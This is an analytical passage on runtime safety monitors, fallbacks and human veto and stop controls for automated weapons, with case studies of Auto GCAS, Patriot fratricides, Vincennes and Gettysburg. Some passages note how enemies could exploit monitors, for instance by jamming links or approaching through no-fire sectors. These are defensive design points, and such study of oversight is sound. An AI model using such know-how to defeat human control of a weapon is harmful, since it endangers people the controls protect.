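Developers of the collision avoidance system gave as much attention to avoiding false activations as to preventing collisions. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the designers ranked their aims as do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. This order makes sense because pilots can turn the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots do so, and they would then lose all its protection.

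In 1995, researchers had pilots dive towards the ground and recover when they no longer felt comfortable, to decide when a pull-up was necessary. From the results, they classed a pull-up as a nuisance if the system starts it 1.5 seconds or more before the last moment at which the aircraft could still avoid the ground. A test team flew 141 hours and made about 1,600 automatic recoveries before the system entered service, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Neither Lockheed Martin nor the laboratory seems to have published a count of false activations in service, so outsiders cannot compare them with the saves.

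Auto GCAS did not prevent an F-16 crash near Osan, South Korea, in May 2023. The aircraft partly lost electrical power 11 seconds after taking off into cloud. The U.S. Air Force investigation found that the pilot's instruments then showed a false horizon without warning of a failure. The pilot became disoriented, descended, and ejected 710 feet above the ground. Auto GCAS might have helped him, but it was among the systems that failed within 30 seconds of the power loss, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The same electrical fault caused the false horizon and disabled the monitor that was supposed to protect the pilot from its effects.

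Another F-16 crashed near Kunsan that December after its navigation unit failed in cloud, according to Seventh Air Force's *Navigation system failure, severe weather, spatial disorientation lead to F-16C crash*. The summary does not mention Auto GCAS, but under its requirements that system must not act when a supporting subsystem has failed, because with the wrong horizon it could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

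The Air Force still had enough confidence in the system in April 2026 to be expanding and upgrading the F-16 version (Teichmann, 2026, *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system*).

This record supports the use of monitors for no-fire sectors, which also involve a known boundary, a predictable movement and a simple recovery. It is much weaker evidence for monitoring the choice of targets, because people move and enemies hide or deceive, while the ground stays where the map shows it. An unnecessary ceasefire during a missile attack could also lead to the loss of the ship, whereas an unnecessary pull-up usually takes only a few seconds of a pilot's time.

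### Boundaries a monitor can and cannot measure

A sensor can measure a barrel's angle hundreds of times a second, and a monitor can compare that angle with the edge of a no-fire sector. But no instrument measures whether a person is a civilian, which can depend on what the person is doing and why. A monitor meant to block fire at civilians would need its own classifier, which would be as hard to verify as the one it was checking. A second classifier might still catch some mistakes, but if its developers trained it on similar pictures, it would probably share many of the first one's errors.

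Designers can use measurable substitutes, such as the coordinates of a hospital, a radio beacon that friendly troops carry, or a minimum speed for targets, but these may not cover everyone who needs protection. For example, a bus carrying families on an open road may be outside every protected zone, and a monitor that checked only those zones would allow the weapon to fire at it.

The Department of Defense acknowledges that defining a safety boundary with many dimensions and checking it in real time is a significant challenge. Haugh and colleagues add that a monitor would have to detect bad decisions and misread surroundings as well as dangerous movements, which will not always be easy. Civilian research is at an early stage too. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that earlier work on runtime filters focused on problems such as avoiding collisions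 and staying on the road. The paper examines whether a high-level command would later take a vehicle into a restricted region, which is marked on a map, or leave it unable to finish its route.

A monitor can't reliably enforce even a good boundary if its measurements are wrong. If the turret's angle sensor slips by 20 degrees, it will show 70 degrees when the barrel is pointing at 90, inside the forbidden sector. A monitor that reads the same sensor as the aiming software will not intervene, even if its code is correct. A reasonableness check can reject a reading that jumps 20 degrees in a hundredth of a second, since the gun can turn only 0.6 degrees in that time, but it will miss a slow slip. With a second sensor of a different type, the monitor could detect a disagreement but not determine which sensor was right, so it would have to stop the gun whenever the readings differed by more than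 a small amount.

An enemy can also exploit the monitor. Attackers who learned where the turret's no-fire sector began could approach through it. If the turret held fire whenever its radio link failed, they could jam the link. Haugh and colleagues list problems that still need research, including how to resist attacks that deliberately trigger a fail-safe.

### Choosing the fallback

For many machines, the obvious fallback is to stop. Hobbs and colleagues explain that a ground vehicle can stop in a safe place, but an aeroplane has to keep moving and might circle instead. The designer looks for a state that the machine can reach in time and stay in without creating a new danger. The fallback also has to work without the part that failed. For example, a brake that is applied by a spring and released by power will still stop the turret in a blackout, unlike one that needs power to engage.

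A weapon's designers must also consider what the fallback leaves undefended.

| Weapon | Possible fallback | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gate turret | Brake, cut the firing current, sound an alarm and keep the camera running | Guards may reach the gate too late |
| Loitering munition | Fly to an empty area, then land or destroy itself | The area may no longer be empty, or the warhead may survive |
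| Interceptor in flight | Turn away and destroy itself | Debris may fall on people, and the incoming missile continues |
| Ship's gun under missile attack | Use a simpler firing rule or pass the target to another weapon | The simple rule may miss an unusual missile or hit a friendly aircraft |

Restarting the computer is often a reasonable fallback, but it can be far too slow for air defence. A Patriot took 60 to 90 seconds to restart in 1991, during which a Scud could travel 100 to 150 kilometres.

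The best fallback depends on the situation, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a monitor on a warship detects a fault in the classifier of a gun in automatic mode. An approaching object could be a missile, which would kill 20 of the crew if the gun held fire, or a friendly aircraft with 2 people aboard. For simplicity, assume the gun always hits. If the chance that the object is a missile is *q*, holding fire would kill 20 × *q* people on average and firing would kill 2 × (1 − *q*). These are equal when *q* is 2/22, or about 9 per cent, so firing would kill fewer people on average if *q* is higher than that.

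Without a working classifier, the only guide in this example is the mix of objects nearby. In the tense month described earlier, 2 of 2,002 tracks were missiles, or 0.1 per cent, so the gun should hold fire. In the mass attack, 40 of 45 were missiles, or 89 per cent, so it should continue. If the other objects might be airliners with 200 people aboard, the break-even point rises to 91 per cent, and the gun should hold fire even in the mass attack. This calculation counts every death equally and leaves out the law of armed conflict, so it cannot settle what a commander should do. It does show that any fixed fallback would be wrong in at least one of these situations.

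When the classifier is faulty, the gun can often follow a simpler rule instead of holding fire or trusting the classifier. For example, it could engage only objects that are flying below 50 metres, closing faster than 250 metres a second and on course to pass within 200 metres of the ship. A small program can check these three conditions, and a cruising airliner would be too high to meet them. A fast friendly jet returning low over the water might meet all three, so the crew would have to keep such aircraft away while the rule was in force. The crew should select the fallback when they select the gun's mode, because there may be no time to choose once the monitor intervenes.

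Under Directive 3000.09, if an uncrewed platform carrying a semi-autonomous weapon loses communications, the weapon must not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. It may still attack a target that the operator chose before the link failed, so designers have to decide how long that choice remains valid.

Someone must eventually return the weapon to normal use. If the turret stopped because its main software was faulty, a reset may turn the gun back towards the barracks. If the monitor's own sensor failed, a reset will trip the monitor again, and bypassing it removes the protection. The alarm should therefore show which measurement triggered the stop.

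## Giving the operator the means and the time to stop the weapon

A monitor can stop a gun from swinging into a no-fire sector, but it cannot recognize that the man the gun is aimed at is a farmer. An operator might recognize this, and might also notice a fault that nobody thought to monitor. How much harm the operator can then prevent depends on how late the weapon still needs a person's approval, and on whether the operator has a control that still works.

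### Four arrangements

An operator can consent to each shot, consent to a group of targets, veto the choices of a weapon that fires automatically, or activate a weapon within set limits and have no later contact with it.

| Arrangement | What the operator can still stop | What is beyond the operator's reach |
|---|---|---|
| Consent for each shot | A wrong target or a badly timed shot, if the display reveals it | A shot that an electrical fault fires without consent |
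| Consent for a group of targets | The remaining shots, once the first one goes wrong | Mistakes made in quick succession |
| Automatic fire with a veto | An engagement that lasts longer than the operator needs to notice and react | A short burst, or a mistake that the display hides |
| Activation within limits | Before launch, a badly chosen area, duration or type of target | Any later malfunction that the weapon's own limits do not catch |

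Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, adapt a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey. At its upper levels, the operator consents to each shot by finding the target unaided, choosing among targets that a program suggests, or approving the one target that a program has picked. An operator who is shown a school bus ranked above two tanks is more likely to notice the program's mistake than one who is asked to approve the bus alone.

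With group consent, the interval between shots affects how many wrong shots the operator can prevent. Suppose an operator approves six enemy aircraft, and the software then confuses them with six friendly ones crossing their path. The operator needs four seconds to notice the first wrong shot and stop the weapon. If the weapon fires every five seconds, the operator saves five of the six friendly aircraft, but if it fires every half second, all six shots have gone before the operator can stop it.

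US Department of Defense policy calls a weapon "operator-supervised" if its operator can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even when the weapon fails. A stop button does not meet that definition if the damage happens before anyone can press it. Yet the same policy exempts some of these weapons from senior review when they defend bases or crewed vehicles against time-critical or saturation attacks, in which the operator has the least time. The exemption covers only materiel targets such as missiles, which reduces the danger to people, but a weapon could still mistake an airliner for a missile. Amoroso and Tamburrini want people to choose the targets in most cases, but might accept an operator who can only veto the weapon's choices when it defends occupied sites and vehicles. They give the Phalanx, Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS as examples.

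*Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a report by the International Committee of the Red Cross, states that almost all autonomous weapons in service were supervised in real time by people who could divert or deactivate them. Verdiesen (2024), in *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that nobody can intervene once an autonomous weapon has been launched, and therefore proposes wider oversight, including planning before a flight and evaluation after it. Her claim is true of a munition without a radio link, but not of most autonomous weapons in service.

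An operator who cannot contact a weapon after launch has to rely on the limits set beforehand. Suppose a munition searches an area for lorry-mounted radars, and a civilian lorry that its software would mistake for a radar lorry enters the area about once every five hours. The chance of at least one such lorry entering is about 10 per cent during a 30-minute search and 70 per cent during a six-hour search.

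Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, compares such limits to advance care directives, in which patients decide on their treatment in case they later become unable to choose. In an "advance control directive", commanders would authorise a weapon's future actions after working with it in trials and simulations. A simulation can slow down a fast weapon, or speed up a slow one, until people can follow its decisions. This gives commanders time to think, but they cannot provide for unforeseen events, such as a ceasefire an hour after launch. Devitt offers a method for drawing up these directives but does not specify the limits for each weapon.

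### What an operator needs in order to intervene

The ICRC lists three conditions for effective supervision: awareness of the situation, enough time, and a mechanism for taking back control or switching the weapon off. If the operator is to stop a malfunction, awareness has to include a sign that something is wrong and some information that does not come from the faulty part. The operator also needs the authority to act.

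The weapon must show the operator what it is about to do early enough for the operator to stop it. The ICRC explains that supervisors need to know what a system will do next in order to judge whether to intervene. If the gate turret's screen shows "next target: track 18" before the barrel moves, the operator has a moment to object. A screen that changes only when the barrel moves may leave the operator unaware of a mistake until the turret fires.

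Independent information lets the operator judge whether the sign is right. The turret's operator has none, because everything on the screen passes through the software that chooses the target. It could come from a guard at the gate with a radio, or from a second camera whose picture goes straight to the screen.

Operators need the authority to stop the weapon themselves because asking permission takes time. If an operator has 11 seconds to veto a shot and reaching the commander takes 20, a veto that only the commander can approve will come too late. A sensible rule would let any member of the crew stop the weapon but require a senior officer to restart it. Even operators with full authority may not use it. The ICRC warns of a "moral buffer", in which people shift responsibility to a machine that they regard as a legitimate authority. Punishing every mistaken veto would probably make this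 worse.

Meeting some of these conditions is not enough. According to Saǧlam, the Patriot crew at Dhahran had outside warning of the Scud, but restarting the system would have taken at least a minute. A stop button would have been useless because the battery failed to fire.

### A stop button that does not need the software

Two stop buttons can look identical on a console and work quite differently.

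```
Read by the software:
button -> message -> main software -> fire command ends -> gun stops

Independent of the software:
button -> relay opens -> firing current ends -> gun stops
```

A stop command sent to the control software is useful when the software is working but has selected the wrong target. The software can then end the engagement in an orderly way, keep tracking the object and record why the operator intervened. But if the program has frozen while commanding fire, it never reads the command, and the gun keeps firing.

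The second kind uses a relay to cut the firing circuit, whatever the software is doing. The relay should need a current to stay closed, so that a broken wire or a power cut also opens it. On the turret, the button is in a distant shelter, so a small receiver beside the gun has to operate the relay. That receiver needs its own processor, and the stop signal needs its own route to the receiver. If the signal goes through the computer that draws the operator's screen, a crash there could block it.

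Factories have long required a similar way to stop machines. The ICRC describes an American standard under which an industrial robot must have a manual emergency stop that overrides all other controls, removes power from the moving parts and stays in force until someone resets it. Losing power must not make the robot drop a dangerous load. The equivalent rule for a weapon is that cutting the power must not release a bomb or let a heavy barrel swing towards the crew.

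Cutting the firing current does not stop a round already in flight or prevent a hot barrel from igniting a round in the chamber. It also may not stop the motors that turn the gun, which need a brake or a separate switch. Some guns use the force of each shot to load and fire the next without electric current, so their stop control has to physically block the firing mechanism.

The operator also needs to know whether the stop worked. A sensor in the firing circuit can show whether the current has stopped, whereas a light that comes on when the console sends the command shows only that somebody pressed the button. Testers should freeze the main software and then press the button, because a test run while the software is working normally could pass even if someone had wired the button to the wrong computer.

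It helps to give the operator both a "hold fire" control, which can reject one target and leave the weapon ready for the next, and an independent stop, which shuts down all firing. An operator under missile attack who had only the independent stop might hesitate to use it over a single doubtful target.

### How many seconds are left

If a warship's radar first detects a missile 25 kilometres away, the missile will arrive in 83 seconds at 300 metres a second, or in 28 seconds at 900 metres a second, and the operator gets only part of that time.

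In this example, the software needs six seconds to form a reliable track and four more to classify the missile and prepare a launch. The ship's interceptor cannot hit anything closer than 2.5 kilometres. It averages 625 metres a second, so it takes four seconds to reach that distance.

| Step | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time from detection to impact | 83.3 s | 27.8 s |
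| Missile's flight inside the minimum range | −8.3 s | −2.8 s |
| Interceptor's flight to the minimum range | −4 s | −4 s |
| Forming a track | −6 s | −6 s |
| Classifying and preparing to launch | −4 s | −4 s |
| Left for the operator | 61 s | 11 s |

An operator might need two seconds to notice an alert, three to read the track's details, and one to decide and press a button. Those six seconds fit within the time available against either missile. Adding a radio call to the suspected aircraft, with 12 seconds for a reply, brings the total to 18 seconds, which is possible only against the slower missile. Against the faster one, which leaves 11 seconds, the operator has to rely mostly on the ship's own screens. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022) reports that Patriot operators in 2003 had a similar limit of ten seconds to veto the computer's solution.

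The budget also assumes that one interceptor is enough. To have time for a second shot if the first fails, the ship has to check whether the first one worked, which might take five seconds. Against the slower missile, the operator would still have about 48 seconds. Against the faster one, the second interceptor would have to leave 21 seconds after detection, so the first would have to hit by 16 seconds, when the missile is still 10.6 kilometres away. An interceptor needs 17 seconds to fly that far, so the ship would have to launch the first interceptor one second before detecting the missile.

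One way to gain time is to launch first and check during the flight, if the interceptor has a link that can make it turn away or destroy itself. The ship could launch ten seconds after detecting the fast missile, and the two would meet about 6.6 kilometres away, 10.5 seconds later. The operator would have most of those 10.5 seconds to call off the shot. That is close to the 11 seconds available by waiting, but the interception would happen 4 kilometres farther from the ship. Each veto would waste an interceptor, and a veto would fail if the link failed.

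None of this helps against a burst that nobody expected. People take about a quarter of a second to react to a signal they are waiting for, and often a second or more to react to a surprise. The burst at Lohatlha lasted an eighth of a second by the minister's account and two seconds by Engelbrecht's. Nobody could have reacted within an eighth of a second. Within two seconds, someone with a hand on a working stop button might have prevented the last few shots, but the gun was already firing along the line of other guns. Only protections already in place, such as end-stops or a limit on burst length, could have acted sooner.

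### What a veto is worth

If 1 engagement in 1,000 is faulty and the operator catches 90 per cent of the faulty ones in time, the rate of harmful engagements falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000.

That calculation assumes that the fault leaves the operator's display intact. If 30 per cent of the faults also corrupt the display, so that the operator catches none of those, the result is much worse:

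```
harm = f x (c + (1 - c) x (1 - d))

f = share of engagements that are faulty         = 0.001
c = share of faults that corrupt the display     = 0.3
d = share of the other faults the operator stops = 0.9

harm = 0.001 x (0.3 + 0.7 x 0.1)
     = 0.00037, or 3.7 in 10,000
```

The veto now removes 63 per cent of the harm instead of 90. More training cannot make up the difference, because even an operator who caught every visible fault would fail to stop 3 harmful engagements in 10,000. Reducing the share of faults that corrupt the display from 30 to 10 per cent would lower the figure to 1.9 without any improvement in the operator, so for this weapon a second source of information would prevent more harm than perfect attention.

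A veto can also lead to deaths, because operators sometimes stop a sound engagement. If they wrongly veto 1 per cent of sound engagements, then in 10,000 engagements they stop 6.3 faulty ones and about 100 sound ones. Suppose each faulty engagement would have destroyed an airliner with 200 people aboard, and each missile that the ship failed to engage would kill 20 of the crew. The veto would save 1,260 people but lead to about 2,000 deaths. It would save more people than it killed only if operators wrongly vetoed less than about 0.6 per cent of sound engagements. If another weapon stopped half of the missiles that the operator let through, that limit would double.

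The result depends heavily on how often the weapon is wrong. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 engagements were faulty, as might happen with a gun in automatic mode near busy civilian air traffic. The same operator would stop 630 faulty engagements and 90 sound ones, and the veto would clearly be worth having. A commander therefore has more reason to insist on a veto, or on consent for each shot, when most objects nearby are harmless.

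### Jammed and broken links

A weapon with a simple veto continues unless it receives a message telling it to stop, so an enemy can prevent the operator from stopping it by jamming the link. Engineers can avoid this by having the console send a steady signal and fitting the weapon with a relay that opens when the signal is lost. Jamming then stops the weapon. The gate turret already works this way, since it fires only while consent messages keep arriving.

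The engineers have to decide how long a gap between messages to allow. If interference destroyed half of the turret's ten messages a second at random, a relay that opens after two missed messages in a row would open after 0.6 seconds on average, and the gun would be almost useless. A relay that waited for ten misses in a row would open only about once every three and a half minutes. But after a complete loss of the link, the gun could keep firing for about a second and fire ten rounds, which would break the half-second limit in the team's third requirement.

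A cable is better than radio for a weapon that stays in one place, because an enemy has to cut it rather than jam it. A drone or a loitering munition has to use radio. When the link fails, the weapon can abandon its mission, continue towards a target that the operator has already chosen, or choose targets itself. If it abandons the mission, an enemy can defeat it with a jammer. If it continues, it follows the operator's decision, but that decision may be out of date. Suppose the operator chose a lorry parked in a field, and the link failed two minutes before impact. If the lorry then drove into a village, the operator could not call off the attack.

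Until 2023, American policy required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to ensure that a weapon that lost its communications link would not select and engage new targets. The Department of Defense dropped that requirement from the current edition of its directive. However, a weapon designed to select its own targets after losing contact would still count as autonomous and would normally need senior approval.

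Some planners want weapons to be able to act without an operator's control. Puscas describes a 2015 US Air Force concept called "flexible autonomy", in which control can pass between a person and a machine when the person chooses or under built-in rules, for instance when the link fails or too little time remains. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, autonomous weapons are increasingly critical because American forces may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. NDTV reports that the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine also raises the possibility that the speed of future warfare will require "completely autonomous systems".

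The military argument is reasonable, because a weapon that needs constant contact may be useless where it matters most. However, a rule that makes a weapon autonomous when its link fails lets an enemy with a jammer decide when the operator loses the veto. Commanders should therefore approve such a weapon only for places where they would accept automatic fire from the start. They can also set tighter limits in advance for when it loses contact, such as a smaller area, a shorter search or fewer permitted types of target.

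### One operator over many weapons

Suppose eight missiles appear together, all flying at 900 metres a second. The operator has 11 seconds and a quick check takes five, so one person can check two of them. If each shot needs consent, the ship does not fire at the other six, but if the operator has only a veto, the weapon engages them unchecked. Four operators could check all eight if the software divided the missiles among them so that no two operators checked the same one.

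When a fault affects many weapons at once, the operator may not be able to stop them all quickly enough. Suppose one operator supervises 20 turrets that each guard a gate, a software update makes them all fire at passing cars, and stopping each one through a menu takes three seconds. The last turret would continue firing for a minute. A single button that stopped all 20 would be much quicker, but it would leave every gate undefended. Dividing the turrets into groups that use different versions of the software would let the operator stop only the group with the fault. It would also make a fault in all 20 less likely.

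Devitt suggests testing swarms in simulation and showing people the range of results, so that they can set limits before the swarm operates. For slow systems, she suggests condensing long uneventful periods and alerting the operator when something changes. Ocius's Bluebottle, an uncrewed surveillance vessel, already sails by itself and switches to remote operation when it needs human help, for example to avoid a collision. This suits a slow vessel, but it would not suit a missile defence in which every weapon might need human help within the same ten seconds.

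### Displays that help people intervene

Puscas, a researcher at the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, writes that people can control a system only if they can observe its status, predict its behaviour and influence what it does. Designers can help with the first two by showing operators which mode the weapon is in, how close it is to the limits of what it can handle, and what it will do next. The American directive requires a display to make clear which actions the operator must perform and which the weapon will perform itself.

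One researcher whom Puscas interviewed proposed that a system should also be able to prompt the operator with a message such as "I do not know". On the turret, the software could request a new decision when two people cross paths or dust hides the target. This makes good use of the operator's attention, but only for problems that the software detects, so the operator gets no request when it labels the farmer as an attacker with high confidence.

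Other proposals are meant to keep the operator alert during long periods when nothing happens. Britain's Ministry of Defence has suggested giving supervisors defined objects to search for, or boundaries and anomalies to explore. An expert told Puscas that occasional messages could prompt them to check the system's status. Another warned that operators need meaningful tasks. Asking the turret's operator to confirm each hour what the second camera shows would be more useful than asking for a key press, because it would also test the independent source.

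According to Puscas, many specialists think that a simple display merely hides a system's complexity. For example, a green light marked "normal" would be easy to read, but it might mean only that the computer was running, even if the classifier was working in snow and nobody had tested it in those conditions. A better display might show the message "snow: recognition untested" and put the unprocessed camera picture beside the software's labels. Studies of reconnaissance drones found that operators preferred to position the camera and leave the details of flying to the software. An operator who can point a camera independently can look again at a doubtful target.

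The ICRC suggests designing weapons so that the operator always receives an alert, with enough time to intervene or authorise, before an attack begins. On the warship, an 18-second hold would allow a radio call about a slow missile and leave 43 seconds to spare. Against the fast missile, the hold could last at most 11 seconds, and there would be no time for a hold if the crew needed a second shot. The designer could make the hold depend on the missile's speed and distance and show the remaining seconds on the screen. The same countdown should show when a veto will no longer work, so that the operator does not waste time on a shot that nobody can stop.

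Intervening can be dangerous if it suddenly gives a person too much to do. The ICRC compares this with a pilot who takes over from an autopilot without knowing what the aircraft is doing. If vetoing one doubtful track switched a ship's entire defence to manual, the operator would have to deal with the other seven missiles by hand. The control should reject only that track and leave the rest of the defence running, unless the operator has reason to think the fault affects every target.

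## How well operators catch malfunctions

The veto calculation assumed that an operator stops 90 per cent of the faults that a working display reveals. No armed force seems to have published such a rate for real engagements, so the evidence comes from accident inquiries and laboratory experiments. In both, people make three kinds of mistake: they fail to notice that the machine is wrong, they notice a sign of trouble but defer to the machine anyway, or they overrule a machine that was right. Reducing one kind of mistake can increase another. For example, a crew that learns to distrust its weapon will defer to it less often but also reject more of its correct warnings.

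### A Tornado over Kuwait

Late on 22 March 2003, an American Patriot battery watching for ballistic missiles shot down a British Tornado that was returning from Iraq and descending towards an air base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The battery's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the symbol on the screen showed it coming straight at the battery. The crew fired after the system sent an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge and received no reply.

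Britain's inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. That is longer than the ten-second veto Puscas describes for Patriot operators in the same year. The software's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were broad because its designers had based them on missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. A descending Tornado that did not answer the challenge met all the criteria.

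The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not show. The battery had also not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted type of challenge that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, though they would not have helped if the whole IFF set had lost power. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and knew little about which friendly aircraft were in the area.

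The Tornado might have been saved if the crew had waited, since the inquiry judged that the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms.

US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), it concluded that the crew had followed the rules and attributed the misidentification to the failed IFF. That explanation leaves out much of what the British found. A more reliable IFF set would have protected this Tornado, but the software could still have mistaken another friendly jet for a missile if that jet's IFF failed.

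### A Navy jet near Karbala

On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 in central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The two main accounts differ on what the software had detected.

One account comes from *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on the Patriot in the late 1970s and helped the Army investigate the shootings. He writes that after the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before each launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready.

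On 2 April, radar interference created a false track, which the software classified as a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor's seeker then searched for the nonexistent missile and found the F/A-18.

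According to Central Command's summary, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook a Navy jet for a missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery also identified the jet as a missile and decided that its own position was the target. The matching reports made everyone more confident in the identification, and the command centre ordered two launches. The summary does not explain how a jet could resemble a much faster missile.

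The accounts also differ on discipline. Hawley writes that an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer because he had not stopped the interceptor after launch. A Central Command spokeswoman said that no disciplinary action was warranted. Both could be true if senior officers rejected the board's recommendation.

In either account, a safeguard failed. In Hawley's account, the operators' second look depended on a switch whose effect changed with the weapon's mode, and the officer either did not know the mode or forgot it under pressure. In Central Command's account, three groups checked one another, but they were all judging the same misleading track, so their agreement added little evidence even though it felt like confirmation.

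### Trust in the Patriot

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, called the Patriot's missile defence in 2003 a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Eight of those engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the same 30 days.

The Patriot mistakenly shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, a rate of about 0.005 per cent. Those two shootdowns made up 18 per cent of its 11 engagements, the other nine of which were against missiles. The two rates differ so much because nearly everything nearby was harmless, as with the false alarms at the turret's gate. The board concluded that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not skies full of friendly aircraft. It recommended more operator control and better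 displays, software, training and IFF, which had already performed badly in many exercises.

Hawley also blames misplaced trust, but he is less hopeful about what operators can do. Engineers adapted the Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles. The Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where aircraft and missiles are easier to confuse, and its automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence an engagement. When the Army first fielded the Patriot in the 1980s, it told crews not to use that mode. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army came to rely on it while reducing its crews' training and experience.

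Hawley had warned about this in an unpublished 1992 paper. He recalls that a technical specialist on the Army's investigation later told him the paper had predicted everything that happened. This is Hawley's own account, but the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board independently reported that crews had learned to trust the software.

The general whose enquiry led to Hawley's study described the operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks people are very poor at this kind of supervision. He argues that a crew without adequate training leaves the weapon effectively automatic, whatever the rules require. He still supports automatic operation against large missile attacks, which could overwhelm operators who trusted the system too little.

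### The airliner that was climbing

The USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, compared the crew's reports with recordings from Aegis, the ship's combat system.

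| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported or believed |
|---|---|---|
| Height near the time of launch | About 12,000 feet, climbing | About 7,800 feet, descending |
| IFF reply | A civilian code | A military code associated with an F-14 fighter |
| Type of aircraft | No direct measurement | An F-14 preparing to attack |

The captain had about 3 minutes 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. Fogarty found that Aegis had worked as designed. He suggested that stress had led crew members to distort the data unconsciously until it matched the attack they expected.

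The design of the displays made this easier. The large screens did not show height, so someone had to work out whether the aircraft was climbing by comparing successive numbers on a smaller display. An operator had also left the IFF equipment pointed at the airport after the Airbus took off, and it probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground.

Later analysts proposed a further explanation. Aegis had changed the airliner's track number, and the old number went to an American aircraft descending elsewhere. Anyone who asked about the old number could have received that aircraft's height. Nobody has proved that this caused the error, but the turret also reuses track numbers, which could cause the same confusion between a lorry and a pedestrian.

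The crew of the Vincennes effectively overruled correct information from a machine. An officer on board warned that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and the captain of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, had judged that it was not a threat, but neither judgement stopped the launch. A simple program that compared successive heights and displayed "climbing" would have given the Vincennes's captain better information than his crew did, so the case supports more automation as well as better supervision.

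### The Gettysburg investigation

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Its crew had mistaken them for cruise missiles launched by Houthi forces in Yemen. The two people in the first jet ejected and survived. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet.

A year later, in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the Navy blamed too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that people on the cruiser did not speak up firmly enough. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

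Faulty equipment also misled the crew. TWZ reports that the ship's IFF was not working and that the people on watch did not know. The data link for sharing aircraft positions had failed repeatedly. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed and restored it only shortly before the launches. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that observers on the Gettysburg thought all friendly aircraft had already landed. The two jets were labelled "unknown" instead of "friendly".

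A hidden IFF failure is especially dangerous because it makes every friendly aircraft resemble a threat. Suppose a working set gets no reply from 2 per cent of friendly aircraft and from every missile. A missing reply is then 50 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft, so the crew has good reason to treat it as evidence of a missile. A failed set gets no reply from either, so a missing reply no longer helps the crew tell them apart, but the crew can't know this from the display unless it shows the failure.

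Investigators quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* found that people on watch across the group had enough information and time to prevent the incident. They also thought the admiral should have stopped the second shot, which came within about a minute of the first. After the first launch, someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Yet the group's battle watch captain, who was supervising the fight, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes, Marine Corps Times reports.

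The ship targeted a third friendly jet but did not fire at it. The published accounts do not explain why, so nobody outside the Navy can tell whether an operator intervened.

The Navy relieved the ship's captain in January 2025. It has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and begun 15 training initiatives, according to TWZ. The Navy also found that the IFF software problem affected other ships. The spending and training figures don't measure whether crews now catch more faults.

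### Counting the successes

Inquiries begin with disasters, so they can show how operators fail but not how often. Suppose crews faced 20 faulty engagements in a war and stopped 18. They would have caught 90 per cent, but the public would hear only about the two shootdowns they failed to prevent. The public record would be the same if there had been only two faulty engagements and the crews had stopped neither.

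A crew that correctly holds fire may never learn that the track was false, and if it does, it may not write a report.

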